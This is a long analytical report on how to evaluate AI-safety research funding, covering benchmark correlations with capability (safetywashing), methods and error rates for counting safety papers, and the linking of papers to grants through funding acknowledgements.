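Ren and colleagues tried to measure safetywashing in a 2024 paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. They also redefined the term to mean mistaking a technique for safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves the model generally. This can happen without dishonesty or corporate involvement. They thought it could arise from the reputation of famous safety researchers, corporate public relations, or grant applications, but their data cover only benchmarks and they offered no evidence about grants.

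### How the test works

The idea is to find out whether a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as ordinary tests of ability. If it does, a developer can raise the safety score simply by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues went through five steps:

1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects.
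2. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more than the others.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.
4. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.
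5. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In an invented example, five models are tested on two capability benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for knowledge. When two rescaled benchmarks broadly agree, principal component analysis always weights them equally, so a model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model A scores 20 in mathematics, which is 30 points, or 1.32 standard deviations, below the average. Its knowledge score is 0.95 standard deviations below the average, so its capability score is −(1.32 + 0.95)/√2, or about −1.60.

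| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.60 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −1.51 | 45 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 1.29 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 1.82 | 75 | 55 | 40 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

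The last three columns are safety benchmarks. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training.) When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On jailbreaks Σd² is 22, which gives −0.1. A lab could therefore do well on this truthfulness test without any safety research, just by training a stronger model, but that wouldn't reliably help with jailbreaks. On weapons knowledge it would make things worse.

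Five models are far too few for a real study. Two unrelated rankings of five models would still reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is better, but eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they amount to fewer than 26 independent cases.

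### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. They report correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For comparison, they note that American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two college admissions tests, have a correlation of about 82%.

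| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handling sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
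| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| HarmBench (human-written jailbreaks) | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is listed as a safety benchmark because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. That supervision problem is real, but a higher QuALITY score mostly means that a model is better at reading comprehension.

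Benchmarks from the same research area, such as robustness, could give opposite results. ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. For attacks that calculate small changes to an image to cause errors, the correlation was −41.8%. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which areas are distinct from capability, and that researchers have to measure each benchmark.

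The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

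These results don't look self-serving. Hendrycks helped create MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which Ren and colleagues judged resistant to safetywashing, but he also helped create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which did badly.

WMDP's figure is negative because the benchmark tests for dangerous knowledge and inverts the score. It still tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does. But a developer who simply trains a stronger model will get a worse WMDP score, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing.

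BBQ, a test of social bias, is a sound benchmark that has been misused. Its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that gives one may be relying on a stereotype. The designers also included questions that do contain the answer, for comparison. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the others. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the answerable questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

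### Newer models

Ren and colleagues' main analysis used open models from 2024 and earlier. When they added GPT-4o in a separate calculation, it was clearly ahead of all of those models, and the best models are now much stronger than GPT-4o.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. They compared every benchmark with every other instead of calculating a single capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of refusal, meaning whether a model declines harmful requests, were an exception. Desai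 and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the older models.

They also returned to BBQ. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

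They also found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used an AI model to grade the answers, and that this mattered more than whether they measured the same thing. This raises a doubt about the original test, because none of Ren and colleagues' 12 capability benchmarks used an AI grader and most were multiple choice. A multiple-choice safety test might therefore correlate with them partly because of its format. Format can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench uses an AI grader and still had a correlation of 78.7%.

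Studies of AI agents give a less settled picture. Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge in models from 2024 and 2025, and found a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. They also found that the link between a benchmark and capability could depend on the score used. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and flags the unsafe ones, the correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.76 for the headline score but just 0.16 for the share of harmless records correctly left unflagged. Worse, a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the headline score.

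*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents will use dangerous capabilities when they can, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had included an earlier version of the same rating among their safety benchmarks, because researchers used it to measure alignment with human preferences. The rating can therefore serve as a measure of safety in one study and capability in another, which is good evidence for their main complaint.

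### What the test can show about a grant

If a grant produced a benchmark that closely tracks capability, higher scores from newer models are weak evidence that anyone has made AI safer. A safety method that raises a fixed model's score is stronger evidence, because the model's general capability stays about the same. Ren and colleagues warned that researchers tend to abandon such controlled comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

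The date of the benchmark matters too. Ren and colleagues thought that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models and begun to correlate with it only later. A lab that created such a benchmark in 2019 may have done what it promised, so a correlation from 2024 is not a fair test of the original grant.

A benchmark meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities, like those Open Philanthropy funded for AI agents, ought to track ability, so a high correlation between the two is no criticism. TheAgentCompany would presumably fail Ren and colleagues' test, but that grant should be judged by whether people can use the benchmark's scores to spot anything dangerous.

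A low correlation shows even less. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't make a benchmark good, and a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero. Most of their main bias benchmarks had low correlations, so a fairness benchmark could easily pass. Passing would show that fairness differs from general ability, which few people doubt, but not that it is relevant to catastrophic risk. The test can catch one kind of safetywashing, but it can't detect relabelling, which depends on what the lab would have done without the money.

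There is also disagreement about whether safety researchers should work on properties that improve with scale. Ren and colleagues argue that they mostly should not, because developers will improve these properties anyway as they build stronger models. This is sensible advice about where to spend the next dollar, but a correlation with capability does not show that the strongest models do well enough. In the invented example, truthfulness follows capability almost perfectly, and the best model still loses a quarter of the marks. For a system that controls something dangerous, the remaining failures might be the ones that matter, and most benchmarks would not show this. Only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between more and less severe harm. A property may also be needed before scale would supply it.

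Most academic grants pay for methods, experiments and students, and only some produce a benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out research on model transparency, the largest of the five clusters in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, because it had no well-established benchmarks to test.

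## Counting safety papers

An outsider has to judge most academic grants largely by the papers they produce, so counting safety papers is a natural first step. If 30% of a funded lab's papers were about safety, compared with 4% in the whole field, the lab would at least be unusual. But this comparison needs a reliable count for the field, and published totals range from 383 papers to about 45,000. Researchers arrived at these totals by searching different collections, using different methods and different definitions of safety research.

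### Five ways to find safety papers

The easiest method is to search for keywords. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that used a term for AI together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading them, they kept 383, or about one in seven. Keyword searches can return irrelevant papers because words have several meanings. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a term from statistics.

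Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested how well keywords identify safety papers. They compiled 114 safety keywords, including words as common as "testing" and "validation", and tried them on 225 papers with known labels. The keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the other papers. Both rates would probably be lower in a real search. The safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, which made those papers easier to find. And when Roytburg and Miller searched all NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2024, their safety and ethics keywords together matched only 13%, so the false positive rate among ordinary papers must be much lower than 41.3%.

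Following citations can uncover papers that use unexpected words. In 2026 a former trader who was new to AI safety started with about 350 papers and collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. He then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the 3,000 or so that it was confident were safety research. His database now has nearly 4,000 papers. This method inherits the biases of the starting list, so it will miss a university lab that works on the same problems but cites only its own field's literature.

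A third method is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of research articles, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. They then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, to label many more automatically, and trained a statistical model on the results. In a test, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were safety articles (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). A classifier trained this way also reproduces uncertainty in the human labels. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with ETO's staff on only 75%.

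Careful human readers avoid many of these mistakes, but only for the papers they see. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed titles and abstracts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, read further when they were unsure, and kept 80 papers. They corrected an earlier version because a fault in their code had dropped relevant papers before anyone read them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, expanded their earlier collection to 1,780 papers by gathering work from 35 labs and some individual researchers. They acknowledged that this could introduce selection bias. The method favours places already known for safety research, the same problem Steinhardt found in Riedel and Deibel's database.

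The newest method is to give a language model a definition of safety research and have it classify every paper by title and abstract. It can usually distinguish the different meanings of "alignment" from context, and it is cheap enough to use on tens of thousands of papers. But the classification depends on what the researchers chose to put in the abstract. The model may count an ordinary reliability paper as safety research because a lab added a sentence about misaligned AI, or miss a paper that belongs because a professor left out catastrophe to please conference reviewers. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about relabelling, because a relabelled paper differs from an ordinary one mainly in its abstract.

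### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, is the most detailed count of this last kind. Its creators had DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive language model, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on the most advanced models and on misalignment
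- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. It assigned each of them to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. It also recorded which funders the papers acknowledged.

| Year | Share in the safety class | Number in the safety class | All papers accepted |
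|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase must be real, since many more people now work on safety. But some could also come from researchers who had always studied reliability and began to describe their work in terms of misalignment, and we can't distinguish this relabeling from real growth by counting abstracts.

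The Tracker's data from the early years are also a weak basis for judging early grants. Liang's first grant ran from 2017 to 2021, and the Tracker has only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021, so a few mistakes would change the yearly shares considerably.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
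| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Scalable oversight means supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Control research is about using a model safely even if it is misaligned. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them.

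The rubric counts adversarial robustness as safety and puts fairness in another class, which settles part of the argument about relabelling before any papers are counted. If a funder pays two labs for safety research, and one publishes on adversarial attacks and the other on fairness, the Tracker can credit only the first lab, regardless of how relevant either paper is to catastrophic risk.

The Tracker doesn't seem to count all robustness research. It has just 105 safety papers of every kind from 2020 to 2022, and the three conferences almost certainly accepted more than that on adversarial attacks alone. Most papers on image classifiers probably went into the reliability class. Silva explicitly put them there, and counted robustness as safety only for language models and agents. Much of the work that Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness grants were meant to support would not be safety research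 under Silva's rule, though nearly all of it would be under ETO's definition.

### Why the totals differ

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, again roughly 2%. Silva used two DeepSeek language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share classified as safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

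| Count | Where the papers came from | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research of all kinds | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| ETO | The same | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Keyword search and citations | Up to November 2023 | 383 | None given |
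| Claude-read database | Citations | Since 2020 | nearly 4,000 | None given |

ETO has a smaller share than the Tracker, despite using by far the broadest definition, mostly because the two counts cover different years. For 2019 to 2022, the years covered by both the Tracker and ETO's first count, the Tracker's share is only 0.7%, about a third of ETO's. The collections also differ greatly in size. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of English-language AI research. That implies roughly two million AI articles, many of which apply AI in other fields, while the Tracker covers only papers from three selective conferences.

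Changes in record-keeping can affect counts as much as changes in definitions. ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023 imply about 13,500 safety articles with American authors. Its current page on AI safety, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists only 11,829, although research grew quickly in that time. Between the two releases, ETO improved its system for matching authors to organisations. The current page lists 646 safety articles for Carnegie Mellon and 445 for Stanford. Comparisons between universities should use a single release of the data.

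Silva's yearly shares are close to the Tracker's. Both are 1.5% for 2023, and for 2025 Silva's is 6.4% and the Tracker's is 6.1%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because about 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their four classes are nearly the same. The two also agree less closely on individual topics, with adversarial robustness making up 13% of the Tracker's safety papers and 6% of Silva's.

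The agreement does not hold when the definitions of safety differ. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety and found that only 27% were in the new study's safety class, while 31% were in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had counted robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety. Most of the mismatch comes from the difference in definitions rather than from misread papers.

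Silva wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in the abstract. Silva acknowledged that the definition contributes to such results, because it puts most research on social bias in the ethics class. Silva therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers on race, regardless of class, and only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. This is good evidence of how researchers use the word "safety", but it doesn't show whether fairness research helps prevent catastrophe.

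Silva also found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, and concluded that research on catastrophic risk makes up 1.3% of published safety work. Counting only these subjects is too strict, because interpretability and scalable oversight can also address loss of control. But a funder who cares most about those four subjects won't learn much from the total number of safety papers.

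In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that safety research is much broader than work on existential risk. The largest group of the 383 papers they reviewed dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are familiar problems in ordinary machine learning. However, they searched for words beginning with "robust", so they were bound to find a lot of robustness research. They also excluded papers that didn't state a need for safe AI as part of their motivation, so the collection reflects how researchers describe their work.

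The creator of the Claude-read database thought most of its papers were not substantive. He suspected that most researchers were writing to build academic reputations, and called the number of papers compared with the help they provide "pretty depressing". He may be right, and critics of academic grants make a similar complaint. But this was a newcomer's impression, not the result of a rating exercise, and he advised readers not to put much weight on Claude's scores for the papers' novelty and usefulness.

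### False alarms when relevant papers are rare

Even a good classifier can produce a misleading list when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 4.2% of 10,000 papers are relevant, or 420. A classifier that finds 90% of them flags 378. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,580, that adds 192. The list then has 570 "safety papers", and about a third of them are false. In general,

false share = f(1 − p) / (rp + f(1 − p))

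where p is the share of papers that are relevant, r is the share of relevant papers that the classifier finds, and f is the share of irrelevant papers that it wrongly flags. Keeping r at 90% and f at 2%:

| Truly relevant | Flagged as safety | False share of the flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 2.6% | 76% |
| 4.2% | 5.7% | 34% |
| 8.3% | 9.3% | 20% |

In this example, the true share grows almost twelvefold from the first row to the last, but the measured share grows less than fourfold. False positives can therefore make growth look smaller as well as inflate a total.

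The 4.2% in the example is the share of papers the Tracker flagged, so it already includes any false alarms. If its classifier really had these error rates, only about 2.5% of the papers would be relevant, and nearly half of the flagged ones would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate must have been lower at the start, because the Tracker flagged only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019. Even if all nine were mistakes, the rate was about 0.3%. At that rate, with 4.2% of papers relevant, about 8% of the flagged papers would be false alarms. The rate may have risen since, because many more abstracts now mention jailbreaks and harmful outputs. The Tracker's creators published their rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, but their summary of the results gives no error rate.

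ETO's precision of 73.1% also needs care, because the precision of its full count could be higher or lower. Its published scores imply that about 31% of the articles in the test were safety articles, compared with the 2% it finds in AI research generally. They also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles. It must wrongly flag a much smaller share across all AI research, or it would label far more than 2% as safety. The non-safety articles in the test were probably unusually hard to tell apart from safety research, since ETO drew some of its examples from conferences and workshops related to safety.

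Mistakes also cluster in certain subjects. Silva reviewed papers on which two language models disagreed and found 18 errors in the initial screening. All 18 were papers that the study had wrongly kept, including some on the security of narrow models. Robustness professors work near the boundary between that subject and safety research, so a classifier that is accurate across the whole field may be much less accurate for the labs that received safety grants.

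### How to check a count

In a convincing check, at least two experts would rate each paper against a written definition of relevance to catastrophic risk, without knowing the lab, the funder or the classifier's output. They should also read the methods and results, preferably before the abstract and introduction, which are the easiest parts to relabel as safety work.

The experts would also have to rate rejected papers to estimate how many relevant ones the classifier had missed. In the example above, the classifier misses 42 relevant papers among about 9,430 rejections, so the experts would have to read more than 2,200 rejected papers to find ten. They could save time by taking extra papers from the reliability class, where misses are most likely, and then adjusting the totals to correct for the extra papers.

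The study should then report how often the experts agreed, corrected for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how often two raters agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when relevant papers are rare. If two experts each call 4% of papers relevant, they will agree on about 92% by chance, mostly because both say no. Agreement on 95% of papers would then give a kappa of only about 0.35.

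Existing checks fall short of this standard. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who reviewed their language model's decisions on 120 papers. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120, or 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate, with no correction for chance. All 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so the check couldn't find relevant papers that the search had missed.

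Silva did more to check the classification. A language model from a different developer repeated both stages on samples of papers, and one author judged the disagreements. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep as ethics or safety (kappa 0.89), but much less on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper or a side note (kappa 0.46). A measure less affected when most answers fall into one category gave 0.79 for the second question. Silva notes that nobody checked for mistakes that both models might have made, and that agreement between people could not be measured because there was only one human judge.

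The models were least consistent on the question that matters most for relabelling. The Tracker's creators wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, which is even harder to judge, but left this out because language models were poor at it and even human judgements could be contradictory. If experts working blind also disagreed, a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be no settled answer for it to learn.

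## Linking papers to grants

To judge a grant by its papers, an outsider first has to find out which papers it paid for. There are four kinds of evidence:

- Funding acknowledgements, the notes in which researchers name who paid for a paper
- Affiliations, which connect a grant to everything its recipient publishes
- Grant numbers, which connect a paper to one particular award
- Grantee reports, in which researchers tell the funder what they produced

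Affiliations are the easiest to collect, but relying on them credits the funder with too much work. Open Philanthropy lists Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford among the professors it funded for alignment projects. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), which he co-wrote, Hashimoto credited a private foundation and three US government agencies, but not Open Philanthropy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which he also co-wrote, credits Open Philanthropy along with many other funders. An outsider who assigned both papers to the alignment grant would be ignoring the researchers' own account of their funding.

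Grant numbers are the most precise evidence linking a paper to a grant, and some public funders require them. UKRI's *Publishing your research findings* gives British researchers a standard sentence with a place for each number. Australia's main funder of medical research, NHMRC (2025), requires the number in every publication and a list of publications in the final report.

Researchers who credit Open Philanthropy identify their grants less consistently. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives numbers for Florian Tramèr's Swiss and American government awards, but mentions only "a gift from the Open Philanthropy Project". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the title of its Open Philanthropy grant, which identifies the grant as well as a number would.

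### How complete acknowledgements are

The best evidence on how often researchers leave out a funder comes from other fields. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) collects earlier studies of papers from particular funders' grants. Researchers with grants from the Australian medical funder credited it in 75% of 2,962 papers. For a European research programme, 73% of papers had a funding acknowledgement of some kind, and for Dutch climate programmes only 53% did. If Open Philanthropy's grantees behave similarly, a search of acknowledgements will miss between a quarter and a half of their papers.

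Grassano and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. They read 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 with at least one author in the UK, and found that 52% named a funder. They then sampled the other papers and emailed their authors. Most of those who replied had relied on their employer or needed no funding. Grassano and colleagues estimated that fewer than 3% of all the papers had outside funding but didn't mention it.

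Fewer than four in ten authors replied to Grassano and colleagues, who asked only about papers that named no funder. Their estimate therefore leaves out papers that credit only one of two grants, the omission that matters most for judging a single funder. Grantee reports would catch some of these papers, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to claim too many.

Databases that automatically extract funders from papers add errors of their own. Grassano and colleagues checked Web of Science, a large commercial index of research. It recognised 93% of the papers that named a funder, but its list of funders matched theirs in only 68% of the papers they compared. In one paper, the authors wrote "This study was not funded" and then disclosed who had paid for their other work. Web of Science recorded all those organisations as funders of the study.

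Papers also credit the same funder under different names. Web of Science had 6,714 different funder names for the cancer papers, and 3,541 remained after Grassano and colleagues merged the variants. Researchers have credited "Open Philanthropy", "the Open Philanthropy Project", "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" and "Open Philanthropy Foundation funded by the Good Ventures Foundation". A search for "Open Philanthropy" will find all four, but not a paper that credits only Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called.

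### The Tracker's funder data

The AI Safety Research Tracker, which used a language model to identify safety papers from their titles and abstracts, also has the most useful public data on who funds them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the method. The tracker searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper classified as safety research for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.

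Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available full text, about 600 had a verified link to something on the list. Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund was credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

Many of the 600 links have nothing to do with grants. For example, 107 of the papers had an author from Google DeepMind, and 74 had one from OpenAI. The creators call their figures a lower bound. They searched only for organisations on their list and only in the first part of the acknowledgements, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. They covered only papers from the three main conferences, although much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

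In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (about 56%) had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (about 16%). The creators conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. This is probably right, since 804 of the 2026 papers had no link. But the size of the fall in the linked share is uncertain, because a single paper changes the 2019 figure by 11 percentage points. A list compiled by hand may also miss new funders more often than established ones, which would exaggerate the fall.

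### The missing denominator

The 120 papers don't show whether Open Philanthropy paid for ordinary research under a safety label, because the Tracker's creators looked for funders only in papers they had already classed as safety. Their count would be 120 whether researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 150 conference papers altogether, 80% of them about safety, or in 600, only 20% of them about safety.

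A search that classifies papers by their abstracts can miss safety-relevant work such as *Hinted Scaling Laws*. In that paper, van Adrichem and colleagues predict a large model's benchmark performance by testing small models with part of the solution revealed. They write in the introduction that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities, but the abstract covers only the forecasts' accuracy and cost. The search would probably put the paper under general capabilities, and nobody would then check who funded it.

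The share that matters is the number of relevant papers crediting the funder divided by all papers crediting it. An outsider could calculate it as follows:

1. Choose the publications and years in advance, for example every paper at the three conferences since 2019.
2. Search the full text of all of them, including appendices, for every name the funder has used.
3. Read each match, and remove papers that only thank the funder's staff for comments or that credit a grant from another programme, such as biosecurity.
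4. Count a preprint and its conference version as one paper.
5. Have experts rate the remaining papers for relevance to catastrophic risk without knowing who funded them.
6. Divide the number of relevant papers by the number of papers rated.
7. Get complete publication lists from some grantees and use them to estimate what the search missed.

Suppose the search leaves 360 papers and the experts judge 162 of them (45%) relevant. The grantees' lists then suggest that only 75% of the papers can be identified from acknowledgements, so there should be 480 in all. If a fifth of the missing 120 are relevant, that adds 24, and the share falls to 186 out of 480, or 39%. The missing papers may well be less relevant, because a professor is more likely to remember to acknowledge a safety funder when writing a safety paper.

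Most of this is feasible now. The Tracker's creators have published their code, and 53,466 accepted papers fall outside their safety class. Getting the full text of these papers would be tedious. The expert ratings would cost the most, but the experts would need to read only the few hundred papers that credit the funder.

Evaluators should report the result for each grant as well as for the funder as a whole. An average of 39% could mean that most labs did some relevant work, or that a few labs did nearly all of it.

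### Several funders for one paper

Scientific papers commonly have more than one funder. Among the cancer papers that named a funder, 64% named at least two, and the average was 3.3. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a paper on how researchers measure reasoning in language models, is a good example from machine learning because its acknowledgement lists each author's funding.

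The paper names Germany's research ministry, the European Union's Digital Europe Programme and Open Philanthropy as funders, along with a Google PhD fellowship. Some of the authors also thank two doctoral programmes for "support". Grassano and colleagues counted support only when they could tell it was financial, so their rule would exclude the doctoral programmes.

There are several reasonable ways to divide credit for the paper among its funding sources. Each source can get credit for the whole paper or for an equal share of it. Credit can also be split equally among the six authors, with each author's sixth divided equally among that author's funders. A stricter method counts only the two authors who led the experiments.

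| Source | Whole paper each | Equal shares | By author | By who led the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| German research ministry | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Digital Europe Programme | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Google PhD fellowship | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| No source named | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Open Philanthropy's share of a paper ranges from all to none. The two authors who credit Open Philanthropy also credit the German ministry. One helped conceive the study and write the paper, and the other gave feedback and advice.

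How to count a paper with several funders depends on the question. An estimate of the share of a funder's papers that are relevant to safety can reasonably count each paper once, since having other funders doesn't make a paper less relevant. A comparison of cost per paper between funders has to divide the credit for a shared paper, or each funder will get full credit for it. No method of dividing credit can show whether a paper would have been written without Open Philanthropy's money.

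### The dispute over Neil Thompson's lab

In July 2024 a pseudonymous critic, defun, questioned three Open Philanthropy grants totaling $16.7 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The research, led by Neil Thompson, covers trends in AI and computing and their effects. The grants were $550,688 in 2020, $13,277,348 in 2022 and $2,911,324 in 2023. In *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, defun (2024) claimed to have read most of the group's research and couldn't see why it was a good use of the money. The post discussed only two papers, Thompson's most cited and his latest.

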